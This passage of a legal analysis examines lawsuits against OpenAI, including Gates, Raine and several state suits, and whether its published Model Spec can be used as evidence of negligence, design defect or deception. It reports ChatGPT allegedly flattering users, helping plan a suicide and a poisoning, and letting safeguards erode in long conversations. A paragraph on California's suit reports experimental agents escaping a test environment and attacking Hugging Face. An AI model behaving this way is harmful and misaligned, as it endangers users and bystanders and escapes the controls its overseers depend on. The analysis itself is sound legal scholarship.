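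The majority's reasoning creates two problems for an undertaking claim based on the Spec. Publishing a rule about how a model should answer looks like a general aim rather than a specific task to protect James Gates. It is also unclear whom OpenAI was serving. In *Artiglio*, Dow Chemical did its research for Dow Corning. OpenAI provided a service to Cheryl Gates, but it would be hard to argue that she needed ChatGPT to keep her husband safe.

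Gates would have a closer precedent for a claim about monitoring. Severson & Werson, a California law firm, summarizes a 2018 appeal in which the court held that a safety consultant could owe a duty to a client's workers even without taking over all of the employer's safety obligations. Gates could compare OpenAI to the consultant if it actually scanned Cheryl Gates's messages for threats. If it only reserved the right to scan them, it would look more like Dow Chemical, which had a right to inspect but didn't use it. Any duty that came from scanning would still have limits. The court mentioned an earlier case in which a policeman who took a gun from a drunken husband did not become responsible for the wife's safety from then on.

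### Later revisions and the rule on repairs

Gates may also want to show the jury that OpenAI tightened the Spec in October 2025. Section 1151 of the Evidence Code is an obstacle for the negligence claim, because it bars using later improvements to prove negligence or other "culpable conduct".

The California Supreme Court explained why strict liability is different in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974). Darrell Ault was a passenger in a Scout, an off-road vehicle, that plunged 500 feet into a canyon after traveling at 10 to 15 miles per hour. He said the accident happened because the aluminum gear box broke from metal fatigue. The manufacturer blamed the driver or the road. Three years after the accident, the company switched to iron gear boxes, and the trial judge let the jury hear about the switch. The jury awarded Ault $700,000.

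The Supreme Court upheld the award. Section 1151 covers evidence used to prove negligence or blameworthy conduct, and a plaintiff in strict liability doesn't have to prove either. The court also thought that the section's purpose, to encourage repairs, didn't apply to mass manufacturers. A landowner might leave a broken stair alone if repairing it could make him lose a lawsuit, but the court thought a company that makes tens of thousands of vehicles would not keep selling a dangerous one to avoid that risk, because it would face many more lawsuits and ruin its reputation.

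Justice Clark's dissent has some force when applied to the Model Spec, which OpenAI revises several times a year. He observed that carmakers change hundreds of things in every new model, and he thought it absurd to treat each change as an admission of fault. He also worried that jurors would do so anyway. Ault's first trial had ended without a verdict, and in the second his lawyers repeatedly brought up the new gear box. OpenAI could ask the judge to exclude the revisions as more prejudicial than useful, a separate objection that *Ault* does not rule out.

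If Gates brings both kinds of claim, the judge could admit a revision for strict liability and tell jurors to ignore it when they consider negligence. Jurors may struggle to do that. Courts have also made an exception in negligence cases, allowing evidence of later changes to show that an improvement was feasible. OpenAI might avoid the exception by conceding feasibility.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default between the two alleged poisonings. Even if its release counts as a safety measure, section 1151 could exclude evidence of it only for the first illness, in July. A revision that loosened a rule would not be a safety measure, so section 1151 would not exclude evidence of it.

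Gates benefits from being in a state court. vLex's *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases* describes *Ault*'s approach as controversial, and a 1997 amendment to the federal rules excludes evidence of later repairs in strict liability cases too. But OpenAI is headquartered in California, and a defendant sued in its home state's courts generally cannot move the case to federal court just because the plaintiff lives elsewhere. *Ault* will therefore probably apply.

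### Does this punish publication?

OpenAI could argue that the concern behind the rule on repairs applies equally to publishing a Model Spec. Suppose two developers sell equally safe chatbots, but only one publishes detailed rules. If those rules cause it to lose cases that its competitor would win, the competitor was smarter not to publish, and the public knows less about both products.

California's judges have argued for decades about whether basing liability on an organization's own safety rules discourages it from writing them. In *Peterson*, the American Civil Liberties Union, which might have been expected to favor suits against the police, joined other groups in asking the court not to base liability on a department's manual alone, because it feared that departments would stop writing rules. Justice Richardson agreed in his dissent and found it "highly ironic" that guidelines meant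 to protect a city from lawsuits could now be the sole basis for losing one. The majority rejected the warning in a footnote with little explanation. The legislature later abolished the presumption, which suggests that the warning had some effect, or at least that cities found *Peterson* too harsh.

The court had answered a milder version of the objection in *Dillenbeck*. It reasoned that safety rules prevent accidents, so an employer who drops them will probably pay more in damages overall. It added that a rule is only evidence, and that the employer can explain why it asked for extra care.

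That answer works less well for a published specification, because a developer can keep its rules without publishing them. But secrecy would not protect it for long. A plaintiff can demand internal documents once a case gets past the early motions, and a secret rulebook might look worse to a jury than a public one. Publication mainly helps people find out before they sue that a reply broke the rules. I expect this to bring more lawsuits, but mostly ones in which the company's own standard gives the plaintiff some reason to complain.

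The more serious danger is that companies may write vague rules. Under *Dillenbeck*, a specific rule is good evidence but an empty one is inadmissible, so a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer empty ones. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026) expects courts to base their idea of reasonable care partly on companies' internal policies, and advises companies to be cautious in how they talk about their commitment to best practices. Fear of liability can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, according to an article summarized in The ALI Adviser, an American Law Institute blog.

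Some published commitments are already vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' plans for managing severe risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. The study suggests that low scores may be natural in such a young field, so fear of lawsuits may not explain them.

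If courts ignored published rules, a developer could publish strict rules, gain trust from them, and train its models on looser ones. The developer might face state consumer-protection suits, but those would not compensate an injured bystander.

The objection is therefore convincing against a presumption of negligence like the one in *Peterson*, but much weaker against letting a jury weigh the Spec with the other evidence. Clearly instructing the jury that a company may aim higher than the law requires would remove much of the remaining unfairness. Publication also has some benefit in court, as *Jutzi* shows, because a developer can show the jury a thoughtful written policy.

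### Custom and other developers' specifications

If a developer's own rules are vague or missing, a plaintiff can compare the developer with the rest of its industry. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision by a federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928, a gale sank coal barges that two tugs were towing up the Atlantic coast. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs had taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Although few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable. He reasoned that custom is evidence of reasonable care, but a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution, and "courts must in the end say what is required".

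OpenAI could not escape liability just by showing that every chatbot was sycophantic in 2025, a claim that Cheng and colleagues' results would partly support. Gates could cite the tug radio case to argue that a company can be at fault even when its whole industry does the same thing. He would then have to show that a fix for sycophancy was as available to OpenAI as radios were to tug owners.

The court in *Dillenbeck* said that a company's breach of its own rule can be stronger evidence of negligence than a departure from custom, because an employee who breaks the rule has ignored both the accepted balance of risks and a direct instruction. That reasoning again assumes a person who disobeys, so it applies less well to a model.

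The industry may not yet have a relevant custom. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published safety policies by December 2025. Those policies concern severe risks and give little guidance on how a chatbot should answer a frightened or angry spouse. Behavior specifications are more relevant, but fewer companies have published them, and Anthropic's 2026 constitution came out after the alleged poisonings.

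Custom also depends on what companies do, and a document shows only what they intend. If several rival models available in July 2025 reliably refused to discuss how to hide a poison, that would be better evidence of custom than many specifications forbidding it. If they all answered as GPT-4o allegedly did, OpenAI could argue that it met the standard of its time, although under *The T.J. Hooper* a company can follow industry custom and still be negligent.

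### Proposals for a standard outside the company's control

Some legal scholars want to judge developers by a standard that the developers do not write. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. A developer would meet it by building in specific features, such as checks that stop the system at risky points until it has verified the user's constraints. A court could inspect the product for those features without deciding whether each reply was good. The proposal would remove the incentive to write vague rules, because a developer could not lower the standard by rewording its own document. But the standard is designed for cooperation between a user and an AI agent, and Gates complains that ChatGPT was too cooperative with his wife.

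*Operational Agency* would instead hold developers to the standard of a prudent expert in their field. That standard is close to existing law, and the Model Spec would readily serve as evidence of what one group of experts thought prudent. Gates would still need other experts to say whether they agreed.

Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the best route for most harms from advanced models, and proposes adding a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability. If a new car's brakes fail on the first drive, a jury may infer a defect even though nobody can identify the faulty part. Under the proposal, a jury could similarly infer that a developer was negligent when its model violates legitimate expectations of safe performance.

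This would help Gates connect a bad reply to carelessness by OpenAI, because the reply itself could support an inference of negligence. The Spec would then be evidence of what the model was supposed to do, and so of whether it malfunctioned. A personalized plan for a poisoning would be an obvious malfunction under almost any description of ChatGPT's purpose. The reply about the autopsy would not be an obvious malfunction, since OpenAI could point to passages of the Spec under which the model was supposed to give a frightened user the benefit of the doubt.

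## Raine v. OpenAI: the specification as the defect

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August. Like Gates, they blame GPT-4o and rely on the Model Spec. But Gates alleges that ChatGPT broke OpenAI's rules, while the Raines now argue that the rules themselves made the product dangerous.

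### How the Raines' argument changed

The Raines started out closer to Gates's position. In their original *Complaint* (2025), their lawyers described the Model Specs as "designed to prevent the very harm that killed Adam Raine". They also called the rules contradictory, because OpenAI told the model to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but also to assume best intentions and not to ask users to clarify their intent. They argued that a model following those instructions could not find out whether a request was about suicide. They blamed the contradictions on a rushed launch, alleging that Altman had moved GPT-4o's release up to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, which left a week for safety testing and cut short the work on the Spec.

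In the *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, the lawyers dropped the description of what the Specs were designed to do. They kept the argument about contradictions and also alleged that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on self-harm to keep users talking. The table compares that account with the wording the lawyers quote.

| Document | What the Raines allege | What the quoted wording supports |
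|---|---|---|
| Behavior guidelines, July 2022 | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide | It had to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm |
| Model Spec, 8 May 2024 | OpenAI replaced refusal with an instruction to keep talking | The model should not "change or quit the conversation", but should encourage users to seek support and offer crisis resources |
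| Model Spec, 12 February 2025 | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and only asked the model to "try" to prevent harm | The list does not name self-harm, but a separate rule said the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm" |

The 2022 guidelines were probably narrower than the Raines allege. A boy who writes that life feels meaningless is not asking for content that promotes self-harm, so the guidelines did not clearly require ChatGPT to end that conversation. They would have required ChatGPT to refuse when he asked about methods.

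It is also unclear what OpenAI removed in February 2025. The lawyers reproduce only one earlier list of forbidden content, from 2022, so they have not shown that the May 2024 Spec still listed self-harm as forbidden. They say in one passage that the refusal rule ended in May 2024 and in another that it ended in February 2025. The February list still included information hazards, which in the April version covered detailed steps for harmful acts.

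The Raines' lawyers rely heavily on the word "try". In the passage they quote, OpenAI told the model to "proactively try to prevent imminent real-world harm", and made this a platform rule, which no user could switch off. No chatbot can guarantee it will prevent a death, so "try" is not an obviously weak instruction. The Raines have a stronger argument against the next sentence, where OpenAI warned the model against overstepping or being prescriptive about the solution. A model that follows that advice too closely may be less likely to tell a boy in danger to get help immediately.

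The lawyers themselves date this wording to the February 2025 revision, nine months after the launch, so haste in May 2024 does not explain it either.

Some of the alleged contradictions look smaller in the Spec itself. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI ranked the restrictions on harmful help above the presumption of good intentions, and the model could still ask a distressed user whether he was safe. The lawyers also say that OpenAI programmed the model to ignore the accumulated evidence of Adam's intentions. That claim conflicts with the April instruction to consider a user's history. But OpenAI released the April version on the day Adam died, so the relevant text is the February version, which may have been worded differently on these points.

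The Raines' claim about the mental health guidance holds up best in this comparison. In February 2025, OpenAI told the model to be empathetic, to avoid judgment and to "never change or quit the conversation", where the May 2024 wording was "should not". The quoted guidance included no criteria for deciding when a conversation had become too dangerous to continue.

### From the rules to the replies

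The lawyers summarize the February guidance as three steps: acknowledge the user's feelings, reassure him, and keep him talking. They match these steps to what ChatGPT wrote. In April, Adam said he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT allegedly responded with sympathy, told him he did not owe anyone his survival, and offered to help him write his parents a letter.

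That reply resembles the guidance only in tone. In the same passage, OpenAI told the model to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior" and, when appropriate, to encourage users to seek more support. Offering to help with a farewell letter breaks the rule against encouraging self-harm on any sensible reading. The Raines can blame the Spec for the warmth and for the conversation continuing, but they need another explanation for the worst sentences.

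The lawyers also rely on timing. Adam allegedly went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. They attribute this to the February revision, but a boy whose depression was getting worse might have chatted more and mentioned self-harm more often under any set of rules. ChatGPT had also allegedly begun to discuss suicide methods by January, so the February revision can't explain those early replies, though the May 2024 Spec might help explain them.

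A published rule has no effect on ChatGPT's replies until OpenAI trains a model on it or gives it to the model as an instruction, yet the lawyers also write as if OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT by publishing a new Spec. Adam died 58 days after the February revision, and OpenAI has said that its models usually lag behind the Spec by up to three months, so the version of GPT-4o he used may not have been trained on the new wording. Like Gates, the Raines need the training records, but for the opposite purpose of showing that OpenAI succeeded in teaching the model its rules.

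A competing explanation is that GPT-4o stopped following sound rules in long conversations. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. It said a model might point to a hotline at first but, many messages later, "offer an answer that goes against our safeguards". The Raines' lawyers cite test results that fit this explanation. They say GPT-4o scored 100 percent on requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but 73.5 percent when OpenAI used conversations of several turns.

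That drop is hard to blame on the text of the Spec, which was presumably the same in both kinds of test. In one part of the *First Amended Complaint*, the lawyers call the decline in long conversations a distraction from the real problem, but they rely on it in their negligence and warning claims. California lets plaintiffs plead alternative theories, though a jury may still want to know which one the lawyers believe.

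### Following one clause and breaking another

Suppose the saw company's published rules say the blade will stop within three seconds of the guard going up. One helper loses a finger two seconds after the guard goes up, and another loses one after ten seconds. The first can complain only that the rule allowed too much time, while the second can complain that the saw broke the rule. Both may be right, even if they agree on what the rule says.

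The Model Spec has hundreds of provisions, so ChatGPT can follow one and break another in the same conversation. If the Raines are right, ChatGPT followed the instruction to stay in the conversation and broke the one against enabling self-harm. Cheryl Gates's conversations may have been similar. OpenAI's defaults favored sympathy when she talked about her marriage, but its rules forbade giving a personalized plan for a poisoning.

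The Raines' theory fits design-defect law better than Gates's does, because a reply that follows the Spec results from the design, while one that breaks it looks more like a manufacturing defect. The Raines' lawyers quote Altman telling Tucker Carlson that the Spec shows "how we intend for the model to behave". That remark helps identify the design choice the Raines object to, which OpenAI would then have to justify under *Barker*.

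OpenAI has a respectable case for the choice. A person who confides in someone and gets "I can't answer that" may feel rejected and tell nobody else. Even the clinicians whose open letter the Raines' lawyers cite wanted ChatGPT to do more than refuse. They recommended that it immediately say it isn't human and can't provide the support the user needs, and direct the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. Their proposal is much firmer than the February guidance, though, and suggests that OpenAI had options between refusing to talk and talking for as long as the user liked.

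In *Gates*, OpenAI would more naturally argue that the Spec was an aim and not a promise, since its models did not yet fully follow it. The two defenses are compatible, because a sensible rule can be hard to teach to a model. But praising the Spec in *Raine* as a careful balance of safety and usefulness would hurt OpenAI in *Gates*, because it would make the Spec look more like the "informed judgment" that made the police bulletins useful evidence in *Dillenbeck*. Playing down the Spec in *Gates* as a statement of hopes would earn OpenAI less credit in *Raine* for having told the model not to encourage self-harm.

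The Raines say the rule "Assume best intentions" stopped ChatGPT from acting on obvious danger, while in *Gates* it is probably OpenAI's best defense of the autopsy reply. Gates can fall back on arguing, as the Raines do, that the rule was unreasonable if the jury decides that ChatGPT was following it when taking his wife's story at face value.

### Whether plaintiffs can use the Spec both ways

A plaintiff can argue both that a reasonable developer would have had stricter rules than the Spec and that OpenAI failed to meet even the Spec. In California, a company's safety rule is only evidence of the care it owed, so it does not set an upper limit on that care.

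The Raines measure OpenAI against a rule it had abandoned, arguing that a reasonable company would have kept refusing, or would have had ChatGPT end such conversations automatically and direct users to real help. The argument is clever because OpenAI can hardly say that refusal was impossible if ChatGPT had refused for years. The lawyers add that ChatGPT still refused requests for copyrighted text, such as a whole book. These facts show that refusal was feasible, but not that it was safer for suicidal users, and OpenAI will say it changed the rule because it had learned something.

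A plaintiff who argues both ways has a credibility problem. The reasoning in *Dillenbeck* assumes that whoever wrote the rule thought carefully about safety. The Raines allege that OpenAI rushed its Spec and wrote it to increase engagement. If jurors accept that, they have less reason to treat any clause in it as expert opinion about safety. Gates can avoid some of this problem by relying on clauses plainly meant for safety, such as the ban on detailed instructions for harmful acts. He would find it harder to praise OpenAI's judgment in general and then condemn "Assume best intentions".

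This problem may explain the change between the two Raine complaints. The lawyers removed a statement that OpenAI designed the Specs to prevent Adam's death, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the Specs contributed to it. Tech Justice Law was among the counsel on the original complaint but is not listed on the amended one. It now represents Gates, and through the original Raine complaint it has already endorsed the view that OpenAI wrote the Specs to protect people.

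The Raines also use the Spec in their failure-to-warn claims. They say OpenAI should have told families that it no longer prohibited conversations about suicide. This argument does not depend on the Spec being a promise. OpenAI could answer that it had published the new rules, but that answer is weak for parents who did not know the document existed.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued that the harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product, as quoted by TechSpot. OpenAI pointed out that its terms prohibit users from asking for advice about self-harm. It also cited a provision in which users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth.

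The Spec makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that Adam's use was unforeseeable. OpenAI had written instructions on what to say to suicidal users and which resources to offer them, so it clearly expected such conversations. Under *Barker*, banning a foreseeable use does not rule out liability. Breaking the terms could still be evidence that the user was partly at fault, but jurors may be reluctant to blame a 16-year-old in crisis for that. California also lets minors cancel most contracts. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to the news report *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

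The terms would work differently in *Gates* because the plaintiff is Cheryl Gates's husband, who didn't break them. If she planned a poisoning, her breach would be far more serious than any in *Raine*. Her misuse could reduce OpenAI's share of the blame without counting as her husband's fault.

OpenAI's other arguments concern causation. According to the same news report, OpenAI says Adam had a history of depression and suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and was taking a medication that could worsen such thoughts. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also argues ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

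An earlier illness would not by itself defeat the claim, because ChatGPT only has to be a substantial factor in Adam's death. But *Tate v. Canonica* (1960) gives OpenAI some help against the negligence claims. The California Court of Appeal held that a suicide breaks the chain of causation in an ordinary negligence case if the person understood the act and could control the impulse. The Raines would have to show that Adam lacked that understanding or control, or persuade the court that the rule should not protect a product that allegedly took part in planning the suicide.

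The 100 referrals are good evidence for OpenAI because they suggest the model often did what the Spec asked. But the Raines say OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that nothing stopped the conversations. Unless OpenAI's "more than 100" means several hundred, most of the flagged messages did not get a referral. The Raines can also argue that a referral followed by more discussion of suicide is exactly what the February guidance allowed. Their argument about moderation doesn't depend on the Spec and may be the easiest part of their case to explain to a jury.

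Each side accuses the other of leaving things out. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the original complaint contained selective portions of the chats, and that the company had given the transcripts to the court under seal. It added in December that the Raines had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. If the other part becomes public, outsiders will be able to check how often ChatGPT followed or broke the guidance.

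### The coordinated proceeding

*Raine* is now one of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, proceeding number 5431. Judge Stephen M. Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court heard the request for coordination on 30 January 2026 and granted it on 3 February. His *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists twelve suits from four counties: *Fox*, *Shamblin*, *Madden*, *Brooks*, *Lacey*, *Enneking*, *Irwin*, *Raine*, *First County Bank*, *DeCruise*, *Jacquez* and *Gray*. He declined to add another, *Knowlton*, because he had no information that the lawyers had given proper notice of it.

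OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The Raines may have feared delay, since they had sued months before the others and already had OpenAI's response. Murphy stayed all twelve cases until a trial judge was assigned to the proceeding, which blocked challenges to the complaints, such as demurrers.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* reports that five of the eight suits in the original request were over deaths, including those of two minors. It also reports that four of the eight include negligence per se claims based on the California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The Raines use the same law in their unfair competition claim, but it doesn't help Gates, who would need a law meant to protect people from being poisoned.

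Most of the plaintiffs say ChatGPT harmed the person who was using it. *First County Bank* appears to be the exception. It is apparently the suit over Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her. Fortune (2025) reports that her estate sued OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his delusions. If *First County Bank* is that suit, the proceeding already includes a victim who was not the user, so being a bystander should not keep Gates out.

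Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that Tech Justice Law expects *Gates* and three other new suits to join. They list all four as filed on 14 October 2026. Hindustan Times and other outlets date *Gates* to 5 November, but Bernard and Hendrix published their list on 18 October, so the earlier date is almost certainly right. Gates therefore sued about two weeks before OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec, rather than a week after. If he served OpenAI immediately, its response could have been due in mid-November.

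Joining would let Gates share the cost of getting OpenAI's training records and of arguing about whether a jury may see the Spec, but he might have to wait for a dozen or more other cases. The judge could still try his case separately, since its facts have so little in common with the others.

It is unconfirmed whether *Gates* has joined the proceeding, which judge now runs it, and whether that judge has ruled on a demurrer or set a trial date. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* still described the families as finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

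## The state suits: published safety statements as promises to consumers

The Raines and James Gates are suing over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused their families. State attorneys general can also sue over OpenAI's public statements about ChatGPT. Florida was the first state to sue, on 1 June 2026, and at least ten others have followed.

A false statement can itself violate consumer law, whereas in a negligence case a company's published rule is at most evidence of how much care it should have taken. Suppose the saw company advertises that its blade stops within three seconds, but it takes five, like every other blade on the market, and nobody knows how to make one stop faster. The company may have taken as much care as anyone could ask, but its advertisement is still false. A company that sold a more dangerous saw and promised nothing would be less exposed to this kind of claim, though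 a state could still accuse it of hiding the danger.

### What Florida calls deceptive

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in Highlands County. Florida's *Complaint* has ten counts, including negligence and design defect as well as deception.

Uthmeier objects to OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and to a LinkedIn post telling parents that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". He also cites advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and posts that present it as a way to manage your health. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed to test its models adequately, and that ChatGPT's emotional, first-person style misleads people about what it is.

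Florida does not include the Model Spec among the statements it calls deceptive. Uthmeier mentions it once, to argue that the court has jurisdiction over OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which he says publishes the specifications that set "policies and requirements" for ChatGPT. Gates might find that description useful, but it is only a lawyer's characterization in another case. Leaving the Spec out of the deception claims was probably sensible, because few consumers have read it and OpenAI admits in it that its models fall short. An advertisement without that caveat is easier to challenge as deceptive.

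Florida complains that the advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. OpenAI can point to the notice under ChatGPT's message box, which says so, and to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give "advice on committing crimes". Uthmeier quotes this warning to prove that OpenAI knew of the danger. The same warning shows that OpenAI disclosed the danger, although a parent is unlikely to look for it in a technical report.

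### Promises, praise and aims

In July 2023, OpenAI made a specific promise to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Florida, which dates the pledge to 2022, alleges that the team doing this work received 1 to 2 percent, mostly on the oldest machines, before OpenAI dissolved it. OpenAI's records could settle whether the allegation is true. But a deceptive statement also has to be material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's choice, and someone who wants help with recipes probably does not care how much computing power goes to long-term research.

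Altman's line about Ph.D. experts is general praise. Nobody can measure whether a chatbot is a team of experts, and courts usually expect consumers to discount such boasts. OpenAI's claim that its agent "notably surpasses human performance" on certain data science tasks is more factual, but it describes performance on a test, so bad tax advice does not make it false.

The post about teenagers is harder to classify. "Helps" is a weak promise, but "by default" suggests that the protections work without anyone setting them up. Florida alleges that the free version had no age check and that parents could receive alerts only if they had linked their account to their child's. A court could check both allegations, and both matter to parents. The post is probably the state's best example, and the fraud count relies on it.

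The Model Spec mostly states an aim. OpenAI calls it a description of how it wants its models to behave. A bad reply does not make that description false, because OpenAI may have wanted better behavior and failed to get it. But a company can lie about its aims. In *Edgington v. Fitzmaurice* (1885), an English case, company directors said they were borrowing money to expand when they really needed it to pay debts. Lord Justice Bowen held them liable, writing that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". American courts also treat a false statement of intention as a misrepresentation.

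A plaintiff who calls the Spec deceptive on this ground would need evidence that OpenAI did not mean what it published, such as an instruction to reward replies that the Spec forbids. The sycophancy failure of April 2025 does not clearly qualify, because OpenAI says it weakened its safeguards by accident. A secret, looser rulebook would be much better evidence, because OpenAI assured readers that the public Spec was fully consistent with the behavior it intended.

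### What each law requires

Florida's consumer statute prohibits statements, omissions and practices that are likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, to their detriment. Because the test concerns a reasonable consumer, the state does not have to find a particular person who believed the statement. Even private plaintiffs need not prove that they relied on the seller's statements, as a Florida appeals court confirmed in *Davis v. Powertel* (2000), a case about cell phones secretly locked to one network.

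The table compares the states' main deception claims with the claims that Gates might try.

| Claim | What was wrong with the statement | Reliance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, deceptive practices | Likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Not necessary | Not necessary for penalties |
| Florida, fraudulent misrepresentation | False, material, and meant to make people use the product | Consumers must have relied on it | Necessary |
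| Texas, deceptive practices, suit by the state | False, misleading or deceptive, or left out a known fact in order to win a sale | Necessary only in private suits | Not necessary for penalties |
| California, Unfair Competition Law, private suit for deception | Likely to deceive the public | The plaintiff must have relied on it | Lost money or property |
| California, express warranty | A fact or promise about goods that the goods did not live up to | The statement must be part of the bargain | Necessary |
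| California, negligent misrepresentation | False, with no reasonable ground for believing it | Somebody must have relied on it, though not always the victim | Necessary |

Florida's fraud count is therefore harder to prove than its deception count. Uthmeier alleges that consumers relied on OpenAI's assurances about teenagers, but he does not identify anyone who read the post and signed up because of it. He brings this count only against OpenAI, although he names Altman in the other nine.

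The consumer statute covers any "good or service", so Florida can pursue the deception count without proving that ChatGPT is a product. The statute may also cover people who use ChatGPT for free, since Florida argues that they give their data in exchange.

The penalty is up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The total depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI could owe up to $1 billion if the court counts each of 100,000 misled users as a violation, but no more than $200,000 if it counts each of 20 advertisements instead.

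If Florida won only on deception, OpenAI might be able to comply by rewriting its advertisements and leaving ChatGPT unchanged. But on 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). That argument is more about the models' dangers than about what OpenAI said about them, which helps explain why Florida also sued for unfair practices and public nuisance.

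### The suits that followed

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share lawyers and that long passages of the suits are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, alleged that "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans."

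The eight states also allege that OpenAI's nonprofit status, its unfulfilled computing pledge, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app were part of a false public image. The age ratings may be the most useful of these, because parents see them when deciding whether to let a child install the app. It is unconfirmed whether any of the states cites the Model Spec.

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October. It alleges that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability" (Bot Mutiny, *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT*, 2026), and Florida makes the same allegation word for word. A second count, under a Texas law on children's online safety, does not depend on deception. The state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert to approve new models (Smalley, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*,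 2026). Attorney General Ken Paxton was running for the Senate with support from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, 2026). Paxton's motives have no bearing on whether OpenAI's advertisements misled anyone, though OpenAI may call the suit political.

California's own suit comes closest to treating broken internal rules as deception. It concerns a July 2026 incident in which experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Under this theory, the failure matters because it made the assurance misleading.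 A plaintiff could try the same approach with the Model Spec, but would need to find a statement by OpenAI that its models reliably obeyed the Spec.

OpenAI responded to the eight October suits by saying it has "industry-leading age-specific protections," while admitting that no system is perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also mentioned ChatGPT for Teens, which it introduced in August 2026. These measures may help OpenAI oppose an injunction, but they do not show that its earlier statements were true when it made them.

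None of these suits has a reported ruling on the merits. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, lists Florida's request for an injunction as still under deliberation, though the judge may have ruled on it since.

### Could Gates sue over a broken promise?

Gates would have trouble using any of these theories. Under the Unfair Competition Law, California's attorney general can sue without having lost anything, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let buyers sue over locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." because they said they would not have bought the locks otherwise. Gates apparently bought nothing from OpenAI. He might have a qualifying loss if the couple's shared money paid for a subscription or if his illness cost him wages. The court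 also held that a plaintiff can sue without being entitled to a refund, so such a loss might support a request for an injunction.

Gates would still have to show that he relied on what OpenAI said. In *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), the same court required this of plaintiffs who sue over deceptive statements, although it did not expect smokers to identify one advertisement from a campaign lasting decades. Gates could similarly cite OpenAI's general publicity. He would then need to name something he did because he believed it. He might say, for example, that he knew his wife confided in ChatGPT and did not worry because he thought it would never help anyone commit violence. There are no reports that he has made such a claim, and the Model Spec would be an unlikely source for that belief. Most of the statements Florida cites would not help him either. Altman made the Ph.D. remark between the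 two alleged poisonings, and the farming campaign began in 2026. (If Gates alleged an unfair or unlawful practice that did not involve a false statement, he could avoid proving reliance, but the Spec would then matter less.)

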